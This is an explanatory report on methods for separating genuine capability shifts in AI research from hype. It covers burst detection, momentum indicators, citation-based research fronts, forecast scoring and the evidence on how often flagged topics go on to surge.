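# Telling real shifts in AI research from hype: automated detection methods and the evidence on exaggeration

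## What counts as a research shift and what counts as hype

Horizon scanning is the systematic search for early signs of developments that may need a policy response. Many governments do it, and the OECD's *Building capacity in technology horizon scanning* draws on 129 exercises from 2020 to 2025. Artificial intelligence is hard to scan because researchers publish more about it than any team can read, and companies and newspapers make large claims for it. One response is to use software to flag topics that grow unusually fast in the publication record.

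Most of the analyst's work comes after a detection method flags a trend. If papers on some training technique triple in a year, AI systems may have become able to do something new, but a ministry may also have opened a funding programme, or laboratories may have given existing work a fashionable name. The analyst has to judge which explanation is right before the evidence is complete, and the OECD lists interpreting early signals among the difficulties of scanning.

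Official definitions of horizon scanning do not describe it as prediction. Fraunhofer ISI's *Models of Horizon Scanning* describes a systematic search for early signs of potentially important developments, including weak signals, trends and persistent problems. The European Environment Agency treats scanning as a tool of foresight, which prepares policy for change without trying to forecast it. But an office that flags ten topics out of a hundred is in effect predicting that those ten will matter more than the rest, and it can later check whether they did.

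### Four signals that can rise separately

A "surge" can refer to papers, citations, measured performance or public attention. Any one of these can rise while the others barely change.

Papers are the easiest to count. Because the databases grow, publication share (a topic's papers divided by all papers published that year) is a better measure than a raw count. *A novel approach to predicting exceptional growth in research* (Klavans, Boyack and Murdick, 2020) compares it to market share. But a topic's papers can multiply for reasons unrelated to results. For example, if a ministry funds "AI for crop disease", laboratories that have photographed diseased leaves for years might retitle their work to qualify. The topic's publication share could then double while error rates, citations and newspaper coverage stay the same.

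The citation measure to watch is citation acceleration, the growth from one period to the next in the citations a paper or topic receives, adjusted for growth of the field. The adjustment matters in AI. People who use Adam, a 2014 method for adjusting a neural network's weights during training, routinely cite it, so the rise in its citations as the field grew is not evidence that the method improved.

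Both counts depend on deciding which papers belong to a topic. A research front is a group of recent papers on one problem, linked by citations. A research community, or cluster, is a set of papers that an algorithm groups because they cite each other or have similar text. Klavans and colleagues divided some 43 million documents into 104,677 communities. A new front means that researchers have started to work on the same problem, but not necessarily that they are making progress on it.

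Measured performance usually means scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks. Most benchmarks stop being informative within months or years, once the leading models answer nearly everything correctly. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) therefore puts 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one common scale, without using counts of papers, citations or news articles. The best models gained 0.352 units a year before April 2024 and 0.689 a year afterwards, 1.95 times as fast. The estimated date of this change is several months before the rise of reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer. On this reading, performance began to improve faster before the topic had the name analysts would later use to track it.

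Attention can rise with little new evidence. In June 2022, a Google engineer, Blake Lemoine, told *The Washington Post* that the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient. Newspapers in many countries carried the story, though no new test result supported the claim.

### Capability shifts

A capability shift is a lasting change in what AI systems can do, or in how fast their abilities improve, as shown by measured performance. Papers, citations and attention can give an analyst reason to look for a shift, but they cannot establish that one has happened.

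On the capabilities index kept by the research group Epoch AI, the best models improved by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and by about 15 afterwards. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared how well eight candidate curves predicted data held back from the fit, and found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four metrics. Those three focus heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer and developers can train models on the result. The fourth, an index of coding tasks that allow five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration, though it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models. This evidence supports reporting a shift in programming and mathematics, but leaves open whether the shift extends to work that is harder to check.

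Performance data produce false alarms too. When Ho and colleagues ran their procedure on simulated data that contained no acceleration, it detected one 38% of the time on average. On real data, their figure was 1.95, just short of the threshold of 2 they had set. They recommend the procedure as a monitoring tool alongside other evidence.

### Hype

Hype means claims or attention that go beyond what the evidence supports. The claims may concern one result or a whole field. Attention can be excessive even when no single claim is false. For example, *NLP Meets the World* (2025) defines an "AI bubble" as an unsustainable level of public interest that exceeds what AI can do.

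Every forecast goes beyond present evidence, so going beyond the evidence is not enough to make a claim hype. Intemann (2022), in *Understanding the Problem of "Hype"*, argues that exaggeration becomes hype only when it is inappropriate, and that this depends on two value judgments. The first is about what the audience needs, since a panel of experts reading a grant proposal can discount enthusiasm that would mislead a patient. The second is about how much evidence is enough, given the consequences of being wrong. Two analysts who agree on every fact can therefore still disagree about whether a press release is hype, and counting its enthusiastic words will not settle the disagreement.

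Hype does not require a lie either. Intemann discusses a newspaper article about a stem-cell trial in 18 stroke patients. The article mentioned that the trial tested safety and could not show that the treatment worked, but its headline described researchers as "stunned" by an experiment that helped a patient walk. Reporters can also create hype by omission, for example by writing that athletes use a treatment without mentioning that trials have found no benefit. People who exaggerate may also be sincere. *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (2026) raises this possibility about researchers who came to see their own company's systems as sentient.

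Intemann uses "hype" only for exaggerated benefits and calls exaggerated risk "alarmism". The distinction matters less for detecting capability shifts, because inflated warnings and advertisements both overstate what a system can do.

### What counts can measure

Many people who build detection methods search for "emerging technologies", often without defining the term. In *What Is an Emerging Technology?*, Rotolo, Hicks and Martin (2015) collected 12 studies that define it and drew five attributes from them.

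| Attribute | Meaning | Studies that include it (of 12) | What counts can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radical novelty | A different basic principle, or a new use for an old one | 2 | New clusters of papers or terms, mostly in hindsight |
| Relatively fast growth | Faster than other technologies in the same domain | 3 | Papers, patents or authors per year, once they exist |
| Coherence | A lasting community with a shared vocabulary | 4 | Dense, persistent clusters; new journal categories |
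| Prominent impact | Change in an industry, a discipline or society | 9 | Some effects on research, in hindsight; little about society |
| Uncertainty and ambiguity | Unknown outcomes, and disagreement about uses | 7 | Very little |

Counts work best for novelty, growth and coherence, the attributes that fewest of the 12 studies mention. Nine of the studies include impact, which is what a government cares about, but Rotolo and colleagues found counting methods for it "largely unexplored". *Detecting Emerging Technologies in Artificial Intelligence Scientific Ecosystem Using an Indicator-based Model* (2022) cites a definition for research topics that gets around this by replacing prominent impact with scientific impact, which citations can stand in for. Under that definition, however, a topic can qualify as emerging without affecting anyone outside research.

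Paper counts also detect new technologies late. Rotolo and colleagues describe a technology as most novel in its earliest phase, when it has hardly begun to grow. By the time papers accumulate, the novelty is already wearing off, so counts are better for studying past shifts than for forecasting new ones. For technologies that are still emerging, Rotolo and colleagues suggest reading news articles, editorials and reviews. This is sensible advice, but exaggeration is also common in those sources.

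An emerging technology can also appear without a capability shift, and vice versa. Wireless communication counted as radically novel each time it entered a new domain, although the technology was old. In AI, a larger version of a familiar model may bring a capability shift without any new principle.

### Hype and real change together

People who want a technology to succeed need money and colleagues, and they raise expectations to get them. Rotolo and colleagues call the usual result "over-claimed expectation". People have this incentive whether or not the technology later works, so the analyst has to ask separately whether the research has shifted and whether claims about it are exaggerated. Every combination of answers is possible. In the table below, the retitled crop research and the newspaper story about AI progress are hypothetical examples.

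| | Little or no hype | Hype |
|---|---|---|
| **Capability shift** | Epoch AI reports faster progress on three metrics and states the limits | A newspaper turns the same result into a doubling of progress in every field |
| **No capability shift** | Laboratories retitle their crop-disease research and few people notice | Newspapers report that a chatbot is sentient |

An analyst uses measured performance to judge whether a system has improved, and compares each claim with the evidence offered for it to judge whether the claim is exaggerated. Proof that a company exaggerated is a reason to distrust its announcement, but it does not show that the system has failed to improve.

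Nobody seems to know how many of the topics in the right-hand column eventually lead to advances. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) states that hype sometimes leads to breakthroughs but often does not. Science Media Centre Spain's *How to spot hype in a scientific field* gives a slightly more hopeful account, in which some hyped fields fade but more often than not they bring modest advances in the long term. Both statements could be true, but neither source gives a count.

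A fall in interest is also an unreliable sign that a topic was hype, whether or not attention follows the proposed "hype cycle" of peak, collapse and partial recovery. *NLP Meets the World* recounts the computer scientist James Hendler's explanation of the "AI winter" of the 1980s, when support for the field fell. Expert systems, programs that apply rules taken from human specialists, were succeeding in industry, but AI researchers "disowned" them and moved to topics where there had been less progress.

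### Keeping score

An office that flags topics year after year can measure how well it does. In the invented example below, an office flagged 12 of the 100 AI topics it watched, then checked three years later which topics had surged, meaning that their share of publications had grown by at least 8% a year. Because this measures only publication growth, even a perfect score would not show whether any capability had changed.

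| | Surged | Did not surge | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Flagged** | 6 (hits) | 6 (false alarms) | 12 |
| **Not flagged** | 4 (misses) | 84 (correct rejections) | 88 |
| **Total** | 10 | 90 | 100 |

The base rate is the proportion of all monitored topics that go on to surge, here 10%. Precision is the proportion of flagged topics that did surge: 6 of 12, or 50%. Recall is the proportion of surging topics that the office had flagged: 6 of 10, or 60%. The Critical Success Index (CSI) combines the two kinds of error:

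CSI = hits / (hits + false alarms + misses) = 6 / (6 + 6 + 4) = 37.5%

Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that were right, is (6 + 84) / 100, or 90%. An office that never flagged anything would also be 90% accurate, because it would be right about the 90 topics that did not surge. But it would miss all 10 that did, so its recall and CSI would both be zero.

Weather forecasters met this problem in 1884. *Methodological and conceptual challenges in rare and severe event forecast verification* (Ebert and Milne, 2022) describes the case of Sergeant John Finley of the US Army Signal Corps, who made 2,803 tornado forecasts in three months and got more than 96% right. A critic pointed out that someone who always predicted "no tornado" would have scored 98.2%. Finley did have skill, but the accuracy figure didn't show it. Of his 100 tornado warnings, 28 came true, about 15 times as many as chance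 would produce.

Research surges are also rare. *AI Research Funding Portfolios and Extreme Growth* applied the 8% criterion to 55,975 active clusters and forecast that 3–4% of them would meet it. This is not an observed base rate, but it gives the scale. Suppose the invented office still had a recall of 60% and still wrongly flagged one in fifteen of the topics that do not surge. Among 1,000 topics with a base rate of 3.5%, it would flag 21 correctly and about 64 wrongly. Its precision would fall from 50% to about 25%, even though it was just as good at telling topics apart.

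CSI excludes correct predictions that a topic won't grow, so a large number of quiet topics cannot inflate the score. Klavans and colleagues took it from storm forecasting, partly because decision-makers would understand the comparison. They report that state-of-the-art forecasts of major storms three days ahead are right in one warning out of three and miss about half of the storms, which gives a CSI of 25%. They used the same figure as the threshold for forecasting research growth three years ahead.

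A CSI still needs to be reported with its base rate. An office that flagged all 100 topics in the example would score 10%, but it would score 50% if half the topics surged. Ebert and Milne object to measures like the CSI because they don't correct for chance. They prefer the Peirce skill score, which is recall minus the share of non-surging topics wrongly flagged. An office that flags everything or nothing scores zero on this measure, and the office in the table scores 0.53.

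All these figures are valid only if the test is free of leakage, which occurs when information from after the forecast date enters a test and makes a method look better than it is. If later citations helped the office to "predict" two of its four misses, its CSI would rise from 37.5% to 50%, even though it had not become better at forecasting. Leakage is hard to avoid when researchers test a method on past years. Klavans and colleagues built one model that used 39 million citations from later papers to help assign the papers of 2010 to communities. They calculate that such citations would move less than 1% of papers to a different community each year, but they did not measure the effect on their scores. They place more trust in forecasts for years after they built the model, because they assigned papers from those years to communities without using later citations.

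## How burst detection finds words that suddenly spread

New research topics usually introduce new words, which software can count in titles and abstracts. A burst is a period when a term appears at a much higher rate than its baseline. Burst detection is a family of methods for identifying when a burst begins and ends.

Yearly counts are uneven, so a simple threshold can split one burst into two. If a word appears in 30 titles one year, 12 the next and 35 the year after, an analyst using a threshold of 20 would record two bursts, although most people would see one. Kleinberg (2002), in *Bursty and Hierarchical Structure in Streams*, addressed this by penalising the start of each burst, so that small fluctuations don't create new ones. He first designed the method to organise his own e-mail, which arrives continuously, and then adapted it to conference papers, which arrive in batches.

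### The method step by step

For each year or conference, the batch version uses d, the number of papers, and r, the number of those papers that contain the word. It assumes that the word is always in one of two states, normal or burst, and looks for the sequence of states that best explains the counts.

1. Add up the papers that contain the word in all batches (R) and the papers of every kind (D). The baseline rate is p0 = R/D.
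2. Choose a multiplier s greater than 1. The rate in the burst state is p1 = s × p0.
3. For each batch, calculate the cost of each state from the binomial distribution, which gives the probability of finding r papers with the word among d papers if each has the same chance p of containing it: cost = −ln[C(d, r) × p^r × (1 − p)^(d − r)]. Here C(d, r) is the number of ways to choose r papers from d, and p is p0 in the normal state and p1 in the burst state. The less likely the count, the higher the cost.
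4. Add a cost of γ ln n each time the word enters the burst state, where n is the number of batches and γ (gamma) is a number the analyst chooses. Returning to the normal state costs nothing.
5. Find the sequence of states with the lowest total cost, starting from the normal state.

The number of possible sequences grows from 32 for five batches to more than a quadrillion for 50. The software avoids trying them all by working forward one batch at a time and storing only the best-scoring sequence that ends in each state.

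The weight of a burst is the total cost saved, over its whole length, by using the raised rate instead of the baseline. Since C(d, r) is the same for both states, it cancels, and each batch contributes:

gain = r × ln(p1/p0) + (d − r) × ln((1 − p1)/(1 − p0))

The first term raises the burst state's score for every paper that contains the word, and the second lowers it for every paper that doesn't. Kleinberg ranks all the words in a collection by the weight of their bursts.

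The multiplier s controls how steep a rise has to be, so a high value finds short, sharp bursts and a low value finds long, mild ones. The parameter γ controls how much evidence it takes to start a burst. The penalty for entering a burst is γ ln n, which means the counts must be more than n^γ times as likely under the raised rate as under the baseline. With five batches, that ratio must exceed five to one at γ = 1, Kleinberg's usual setting, and 25 to one at γ = 2.

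### A worked example

Suppose a database adds 1,000 papers a year, and a term appears in 5, 6, 4, 30 and 40 of them in five successive years. The term appears in 85 of the 5,000 papers, so p0 = 0.017. With s = 2, p1 = 0.034. The table shows the gain from the burst state in each year. It also shows the results of the same calculation after only four years, and after seven years if the term appears in 60 papers in the sixth year and 80 in the seventh.

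| Year | Papers with the term | Gain, using 4 years of data | Gain, using 5 years | Gain, using 7 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | −7.9 | −13.9 | −30.1 |
| 2 | 6 | −7.2 | −13.2 | −29.4 |
| 3 | 4 | −8.6 | −14.6 | −30.9 |
| 4 | 30 | 9.7 | 3.9 | −12.0 |
| 5 | 40 | | 11.0 | −4.7 |
| 6 | 60 | | | 9.8 |
| 7 | 80 | | | 24.4 |

The burst state fits worse than the normal state in the first three of the five years and better in the last two. The gain of 3.9 in year four means the count is about 48 times as likely under the raised rate. Entering the burst state adds a penalty of ln 5 = 1.6 when γ = 1, so the best sequence overall is three normal years followed by a two-year burst with a weight of 14.9. Suppressing this burst would require γ above 9. The result is more sensitive to s. With s = 3, the burst shrinks to year five alone, because the 30 papers in year four are then closer to the baseline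 of 17 than to the raised rate of 51.

An office tracking the term live would have calculated its baseline at the end of year four from only four years of data, in which 45 of 4,000 papers, or about 1.1%, used the term. Year four would have stood out more against that baseline, with a gain of 9.7 compared with an entry penalty of 1.4, and the office would have flagged a burst. With seven years of data, the term's later growth raises the baseline and makes the early growth look ordinary, so the burst starts two years later, in year six.

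When burst detection is run on old papers, the start date it gives for a burst depends on what happened afterwards, so it is not the date on which an office would have received a warning. To find the warning date, a tester has to rerun the method for each past year using only the papers available then.

A live result at the end of year four can't show whether the term will reach 40 papers or fall back. If it fell to 5 papers in year five, a five-year calculation would still show a burst in year four, with a gain of 10.9, compared with 3.9 if the term had kept growing. A large weight in a single year therefore doesn't show that a topic will last.

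Tatti (2019), in *Discovering bursts revisited*, argues that using the average of the whole period as the baseline can hide real bursts. He simulated 500 gaps between events, with a burst in the middle covering 300 of them. When he gave the method the true normal rate instead of the overall average, it found a burst much closer to the real one. He proposes searching for the best-fitting baseline and the bursts at the same time. This makes the calculation harder, but he gives fast approximate solutions.

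Rare terms cause the opposite problem. If a term appears in no papers for four years and then in four papers out of 1,000, the standard settings produce a burst, even though all four papers might come from a single laboratory.

### Bursts in conference titles

Kleinberg applied the two-state method, with s = 2, to the titles of papers at two database conferences from 1975 to 2001 and two theoretical computer science conferences from 1969 to 2001. He included every word and did almost no cleaning beyond converting the titles to lower case. He listed the 30 heaviest bursts for each field.

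Most of the words are recognisably technical, whereas a list of the most common words would not be. In the database titles, "relational" burst from 1975 to 1989 and "object-oriented" from 1987 to 1994, while the bursts for "mining", "web" and "xml" began between 1995 and 1999 and were still going when the data ended. In the theory titles, the burst for "quantum" began in 1996 and was also still going. These bursts plausibly reflect what researchers worked on, but Kleinberg judged them by recognising the words and had no independent list of topics to check them against.

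A burst can also reflect a change in spelling or title style rather than a new topic. "Data", "base" and "bases" burst in the 1970s largely because many authors still wrote "database" as two words. "Database" has its own burst from 1982 to 1987, starting just as those for "base" and "bases" end, so a change of spelling can look like one topic replacing another. In the theory titles, "some", "on", "how" and "improved" burst because of fashions in titling. For example, "how" burst from 1982 to 1988, when authors liked titles like "How to construct random functions".

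*Early Detection of Research Trends* (2019) points out that the algorithm analyses every word, including common function words, so the documents need cleaning first. A standard exclusion list would remove "some", "on" and "how" but not "base" or "improved", which are legitimate technical words in other contexts, so someone still has to merge spellings and read the titles.

Seven bursts in each list begin at the first conference in the data, so the method can show when use of these words declined but not when it began to spread. An office that wants early warning should set such bursts aside.

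Changes in writing style can also cause bursts in many words at once. Kleinberg ran the method on the State of the Union addresses of US presidents from 1790 to 2002 and found that the number of bursts rose sharply from the 1970s and 1980s onwards. This was partly because the speeches had become more alike, with repeated key words and many more contractions such as "we've" and "let's". Machine-written text could cause similar bursts in research papers if many authors use systems that favour the same words.

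Kleinberg tested whether the bursts in his e-mail archive of 34,344 messages could be a product of chance. He kept the arrival times but shuffled the messages among them, which removed any link between a message's content and its date. The total weight of all bursts was 369,980 in the real archive, about 15 times the average of 25,141 in 100 shuffled versions. This is good evidence that words in his e-mail clustered in time. It doesn't show that the clusters were important, since a fashion for "how" in titles is also a real cluster. The shuffled archives still produced some bursts, so an analyst who scans thousands of words should expect a few by chance.

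### CiteSpace and the choice of settings

Many analysts encounter the method through CiteSpace, a program for mapping research literature. In *CiteSpace II*, Chen (2006) adapted Kleinberg's algorithm to find the terms that mark a new research front, and linked those terms to the older papers that the front cites. He tried the program on research into mass extinctions and terrorism, and checked the main trends and turning points with experts in each field. Those experts had written the papers that the program identified as turning points, so they were well informed but had some interest in agreeing.

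According to CiteSpace's *Citation Burst*, the software can search for bursts in several kinds of count, including phrases, keywords, citations to a paper, and publications by an author, institution or country. A "burst" in a CiteSpace study may therefore mean that a word spread, that researchers suddenly cited an older paper, or that one university published more. CiteSpace's manual page *4.3 Interpret Results* treats a citation burst as a sign of unusual attention from the scientific community, and a cluster with many strong bursts as an active area or emerging trend. That reading is reasonable, but activity in an area does not show that its research is successful.

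Users can also get more bursts by lowering gamma, or fewer by lengthening the minimum duration. Katsurai and Ono (2019) say in *TrendNets* that Kleinberg's two parameters are difficult to tune together. A count of bursts means little without its settings, and an office that adjusts them after seeing the results can make a favoured topic appear or disappear.

Tuning would be easier with an agreed list of true research bursts, but Katsurai and Ono found no such list, so they generated 50 sets of 5,000 short artificial documents with stable word patterns, then planted bursts in them. Their own method, which looks for sudden increases in pairs of words and has a single parameter, detected the planted bursts better than four other methods, including Kleinberg's. But they designed about 95% of the planted bursts to vanish again, and a method earned credit for finding a burst whether or not it vanished,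 so the test doesn't show whether a method can distinguish a fad from a lasting change.

### Measuring momentum

Kleinberg's method detects when a word's rate is high, whereas *Topic Dynamics* (He and Parker, 2010) detects when its growth is speeding up. It applies a stock-market indicator called moving average convergence/divergence (MACD) to the yearly frequency of a research topic instead of a share price.

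The calculation uses exponential moving averages, which give recent years more weight than earlier ones. He and Parker take a four-year average and subtract an eight-year average. The short average reacts faster, so the difference is positive when a topic is growing. They then subtract a five-year moving average of that difference. The result, which they call the histogram, is positive when the topic is growing faster than it has recently. They define a burst as a period in which the histogram stays positive.

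If both averages start at the first year's count, the histogram for the term in the worked example is about 2.9 in year four and 4.3 in year five. If the term then stayed at 40 papers a year, the histogram would fall below zero in year nine. The burst would end because growth had stopped, even though researchers still used the term just as often. The histogram is slightly positive in year two, when the count rises from 5 to 6, so an office would need to set a minimum strength to avoid flagging changes that small.

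Because the indicator uses only past values, the result for year four stays the same when data for year five arrive, which is an advantage for live monitoring. The calculation is also fast. He and Parker processed about 50,000 medical subject headings, attached to 19 million records in the biomedical database PubMed, in a few minutes. Their objection that Kleinberg's model suits a continuous stream better than papers released in batches applies to his e-mail version, but not to his version for conference papers, which handles batches.

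He and Parker compared the two approaches on the same database-conference titles that Kleinberg had used. The momentum model's burst for "web" began in 1995, three years before Kleinberg's, and its burst for "warehouse" began in 1994, two years before his. But Kleinberg's list has one long burst for "model", from 1975 to 1992, while the momentum model found 14 short ones that continue until 1998. The comparison is somewhat uneven, because it shows every momentum burst but only the heaviest Kleinberg burst for each word. Still, it suggests that the momentum model gives earlier warnings, but also many more of them.

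Their check against history is weaker evidence, because some good matches are easy to find with 50,000 headings and almost six decades of events to choose from. They found a burst in papers on morphine from 1965 to 1975, close to the dates of the Vietnam War, and one in papers on sexually transmitted diseases that began in 1982, as awareness of AIDS grew. The examples do show that a war or an epidemic can cause a burst without any prior advance in research.

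Another group of computer scientists adapted the indicator to 2.6 million computer science abstracts from 1988 to 2017. They counted the share of each year's abstracts that contained a term, corrected for changes in abstract length, and used longer averages of six and twelve years. They also divided the score by the square root of the term's historical maximum, because small percentage changes in very common words such as "data" otherwise produced large scores.

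The strongest bursts included "deep learning" and "convolutional neural network", but also fragments of the publisher Elsevier's copyright notice, which appeared at the end of many abstracts. "Novel" also scored highly, because authors increasingly used the word to describe their own work. The researchers grouped the top 500 terms by how often they appeared together and removed the publishing boilerplate by hand, which left 114 groups. So people had to inspect the output before using it, even though the database was limited to computer science.

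They then trained a classifier, a program that learns to sort cases from examples, to predict whether a bursting term would be more or less common three years later. It was right about 80% of the time. Guessing would have scored about 50%, because they had balanced the training data so that rises and falls were equally frequent. The result suggests that the shape of a term's past growth gives some information about its future. But they tested the classifier by repeatedly holding back a tenth of the cases, and the same term could supply cases in several years. Unless they kept each term's years together, the classifier could have been trained on later years of a term and tested on earlier ones, which is a form of leakage. The task was also easier than horizon scanning, because a small rise counted as much as a surge and terms that had not yet appeared were excluded.

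### How often bursting topics go on to surge

Gracia (2026) ran a harder test in *Sealed bets on emerging research topics*, applying Kleinberg's method to PubMed as it would have looked on 30 June of each year from 2017 to 2022 and listing the top 20 topics each time. A topic counted as a surge if its yearly number of papers at least tripled between the year before the list and the third year after it, and reached at least 100. It counted as a failure if that number fell by 30% or more over the same period.

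| Method of choosing 120 topics | Surges | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 1.8 | 10.3 |
| Most papers in the previous year | 0 | 5 |
| Fastest simple growth | 22 | 47 |
| Burst detection | 45 | 10 |

Of the topics that burst detection picked, 37.5% surged, about 25 times the rate for topics chosen at random. It also found twice as many surges as a simple growth ranking, with far fewer failures. This is probably because simple growth ratios favour tiny topics, where a few extra papers produce a large ratio, while Kleinberg's weight takes the number of papers into account. However, more than half of its picks neither surged nor failed, and it avoided failures no better than chance.

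These figures call for caution. Gracia measured growth from the year before each list, so part of a topic's surge could have happened before the method chose it. He used a 2026 copy of the database, which contains some records added or revised since those years. His company also has a competing detector, with an unpublished design, that he reports was much more accurate on the same test. The results come from biomedicine, where topics may grow differently than in AI. Gracia found no study that had used burst detection on PubMed to make predictions and then waited to see whether they came true. For AI conferences, *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) tests a rule based on growth in paper counts rather than burst detection.

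On this evidence, a burst is a useful reason to look at a topic. It shows that a term appeared in a larger share of papers than expected from its own baseline, by enough to outweigh the penalty for starting a burst. If an analyst has also ruled out artifacts of spelling, style and publishing, it suggests that more researchers are working on the subject. It doesn't show that the subject is new, that the growth will last, or that any system performs better.

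New AI terms often fade quickly, so lasting growth can't be assumed. *Measuring scientific buzz* (Vasan and West, 2018) followed keywords that first appeared in AI papers between 2003 and 2014. Nearly 80% did not survive beyond their first year, and fewer than 9% appeared in more than four papers. The study therefore ran Kleinberg's algorithm only on keywords with at least 20 papers. This threshold removes much of the noise but also delays detection. The term in the worked example would not have qualified until year four.

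The end of a burst is just as hard to interpret. Researchers at the US Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) propose that as a new technology develops, its vocabulary becomes more specialised and turns into new, related terms. A word can then become less common while the technology advances. Authors may also stop mentioning a method in their abstracts because everyone uses it.

Vasan and West looked for bursts in AI keywords from 1990 to 2016. By far the largest was for "neural networks", which lasted from 1991 to 2000, and they saw no powerful bursts between 2005 and 2012. In 2012, a neural network won the ImageNet image-recognition contest by a wide margin, which set off the boom in deep learning. An office that relied on keyword bursts would have had its strongest signal more than a decade before that jump in measured performance, and little warning in the years just before it.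 The term's popularity in the 1990s had also raised its baseline, so a second rise would have had to be larger to count as a burst.

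## How citation links identify new research fronts

Authors who use different words for the same idea often cite the same papers, so citations can show that researchers share a problem before they agree on a name for it. Changes in spelling and title style, which cause false bursts in word use, have little effect on citations. However, some citation methods only work once later papers have appeared.

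### Three ways to link papers

This example uses five papers on a hypothetical training technique. Papers A and B appeared in 2021. Papers C and D appeared in 2023, and each cites both A and B. Paper E appeared in 2024 and cites B and C. Nobody has cited D or E yet.

| Method | Links two papers when | Links among the five papers |
|---|---|---|
| Direct citation | One cites the other | C–A, C–B, D–A, D–B, E–B, E–C |
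| Bibliographic coupling | Both cite the same earlier paper | C–D (two shared references), C–E and D–E (one each) |
| Co-citation | A later paper cites both | A–B (cited together twice), B–C (once) |

Direct citation connects all five papers. Coupling connects the three recent ones, and co-citation connects the three that somebody has cited.

A paper's reference list is complete on the day of publication, so direct citation and coupling can place D and E as soon as they enter the database. Co-citation can't link E to anything until a later paper cites it together with an earlier one. To get around this, analysts often cluster the cited papers first, then assign each recent paper to the clusters it cites. Boyack and Klavans (2010), in *Co-Citation Analysis, Bibliographic Coupling, and Direct Citation*, call this two-step method co-citation analysis. This method would put D in a cluster with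 A and B immediately. But a new cluster still can't form until its founding papers have been cited enough, so the first papers on a new topic end up in clusters built around older work.

Direct citation has a different weakness because it can only link two papers if both are in the database. If the database began in 2022, A and B would be missing, and the only direct link left would be between E and C. Coupling would still connect C, D and E, because it can use shared references to papers outside the database.

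### Speed and accuracy

In *Comparative study on methods of detecting research fronts*, Shibata, Kajikawa and colleagues (2009) tested all three methods on research into gallium nitride, complex networks and carbon nanotubes. They compared the size of the emerging clusters, the average publication year of the papers in them, and how densely the papers were linked. Co-citation performed worst and direct citation performed best, because direct citation found large, young clusters earliest.

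The test put co-citation at a disadvantage. As Boyack and Klavans point out, Shibata and colleagues used only citations between papers in the same dataset and left out the step that assigns recent papers to clusters. Co-citation therefore could not include a paper that no other paper in the dataset had cited. Using only citations within the dataset must also have weakened bibliographic coupling, because it removed every shared reference to a paper outside the dataset.

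Boyack and Klavans compared the methods on 2.15 million biomedical papers from 2004 to 2008, this time using outside references as well. They checked whether papers in the same cluster used similar words, and whether papers funded by the same grant landed in the same cluster. Coupling did best on both measures. Co-citation analysis scored 5% lower on wording and 3% lower on grants, while direct citation scored 29% and 8% lower. Adding words from the papers to the coupling method improved both scores by 1.7%.

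These results are compatible with the earlier study because Boyack and Klavans measured how well the clusters matched real topics, while Shibata and colleagues focused mainly on how early they appeared. Direct citation also needs many years of data to collect enough links, so a five-year dataset puts it at a disadvantage. An office with decades of records has good reason to try direct citation, but one with only a few recent years would do better with coupling.

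The choice of method matters because coupling and co-citation can select quite different papers. In an earlier comparison by Jarneving, reviewed by Boyack and Klavans, coupling clustered 1,691 papers and co-citation clustered 2,094, but only 612 papers appeared in both. An analyst who finds a promising front should check whether a second method also finds it.

### Clarivate's research fronts

Clarivate, the company that owns the Web of Science citation database, publishes a widely reported list of research fronts each year with the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Clarivate's *Research Fronts* describes how the company builds them from co-citations:

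1. Take the highly cited papers of roughly the last five years, meaning the top 1% in their field and year of publication. These are the candidate core papers.
2. For each pair, count the later papers that cite both. Discard pairs with fewer than two.
3. Adjust the count for how often other papers cite each member of the pair:

   normalised co-citation = papers citing both A and B / √(citations to A × citations to B)

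The method discards pairs of papers that score below 0.1. It then uses single-link clustering, which starts with a remaining pair and adds every paper linked to a paper already in the group, until there are no more to add. Each group is named after frequent words in its titles, and the average publication year of its core papers serves as a measure of "hotness".

In the five-paper example, A has two citations and B has three. Two papers cite both A and B, so the pair's score is 2/√6, or 0.82. The pair B and C fails at step 2 because only one paper cites both.

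The adjustment in step 3 stops very famous papers from linking unrelated work into one front. Suppose 60 papers cite a new result, 50 of them also cite Adam, the standard training method, and Adam has 10,000 citations in total. The score is 50/√(60 × 10,000), or 0.06, so the new result and Adam are not grouped together. Two specialised papers with 40 and 60 citations, cited together 20 times, would score 0.41 and form a front.

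Single-link clustering can produce long chains. If A is linked to B and B to C, all three join the same front, even if nobody has cited A and C together. A newer Clarivate product uses the Leiden algorithm instead and limits each topic to 3 to 25 core papers. According to Clarivate's *Definitions*, the company updates these topics every month and requires the papers that cite the core to be no more than two and a half years old on average.

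According to Clarivate's *2025 Research Fronts Report* (2025), Clarivate and the Academy selected 107 "hot" fronts and 18 "emerging" ones from 13,830, then added three from another database to reach 110 hot fronts. A notice in Chinese, ScienceNet's *2026研究前沿发布暨研讨会* (2026), announces the next edition for 9 December 2026, with 110 hot fronts, ten in each of 11 research areas, and 13 emerging fronts, all chosen from 14,337.

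The full report on an earlier edition, the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Clarivate's *2024研究前沿* (2024), gives the selection rules. In the main procedure, analysts ranked the fronts in each subject by total citations, kept the top 10%, and picked the youngest by average publication year. For emerging fronts, they considered only those whose core papers had an average date after June 2022. Subject specialists then adjusted and merged the candidates.

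The rules set the number of hot fronts at ten per area, so that number doesn't measure the pace of science. The number of emerging fronts varies, but it depends partly on the analysts' judgement. Clarivate's *Twelfth Annual “Research Fronts Report” Highlights Hot and Emerging Fields* (2025) presents independence from human indexers and analysts as an advantage of the method. That is true of the clustering, but people still choose which 1% or so of the clusters to publicise.

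More than half of the emerging fronts in the 2025 edition involve AI, according to the Chinese Academy of Sciences' *2025 Research Fronts Released* (2025). Clarivate highlights three of these: uses of ChatGPT in medicine and health, AI that predicts and designs the structures of biological molecules, and the uses and risks of generative AI in business. In clinical medicine, four of the seven emerging fronts concern large AI models in healthcare, according to a Tsinghua University professor in China Daily's *China narrows scientific research lead held by United States* (2025).

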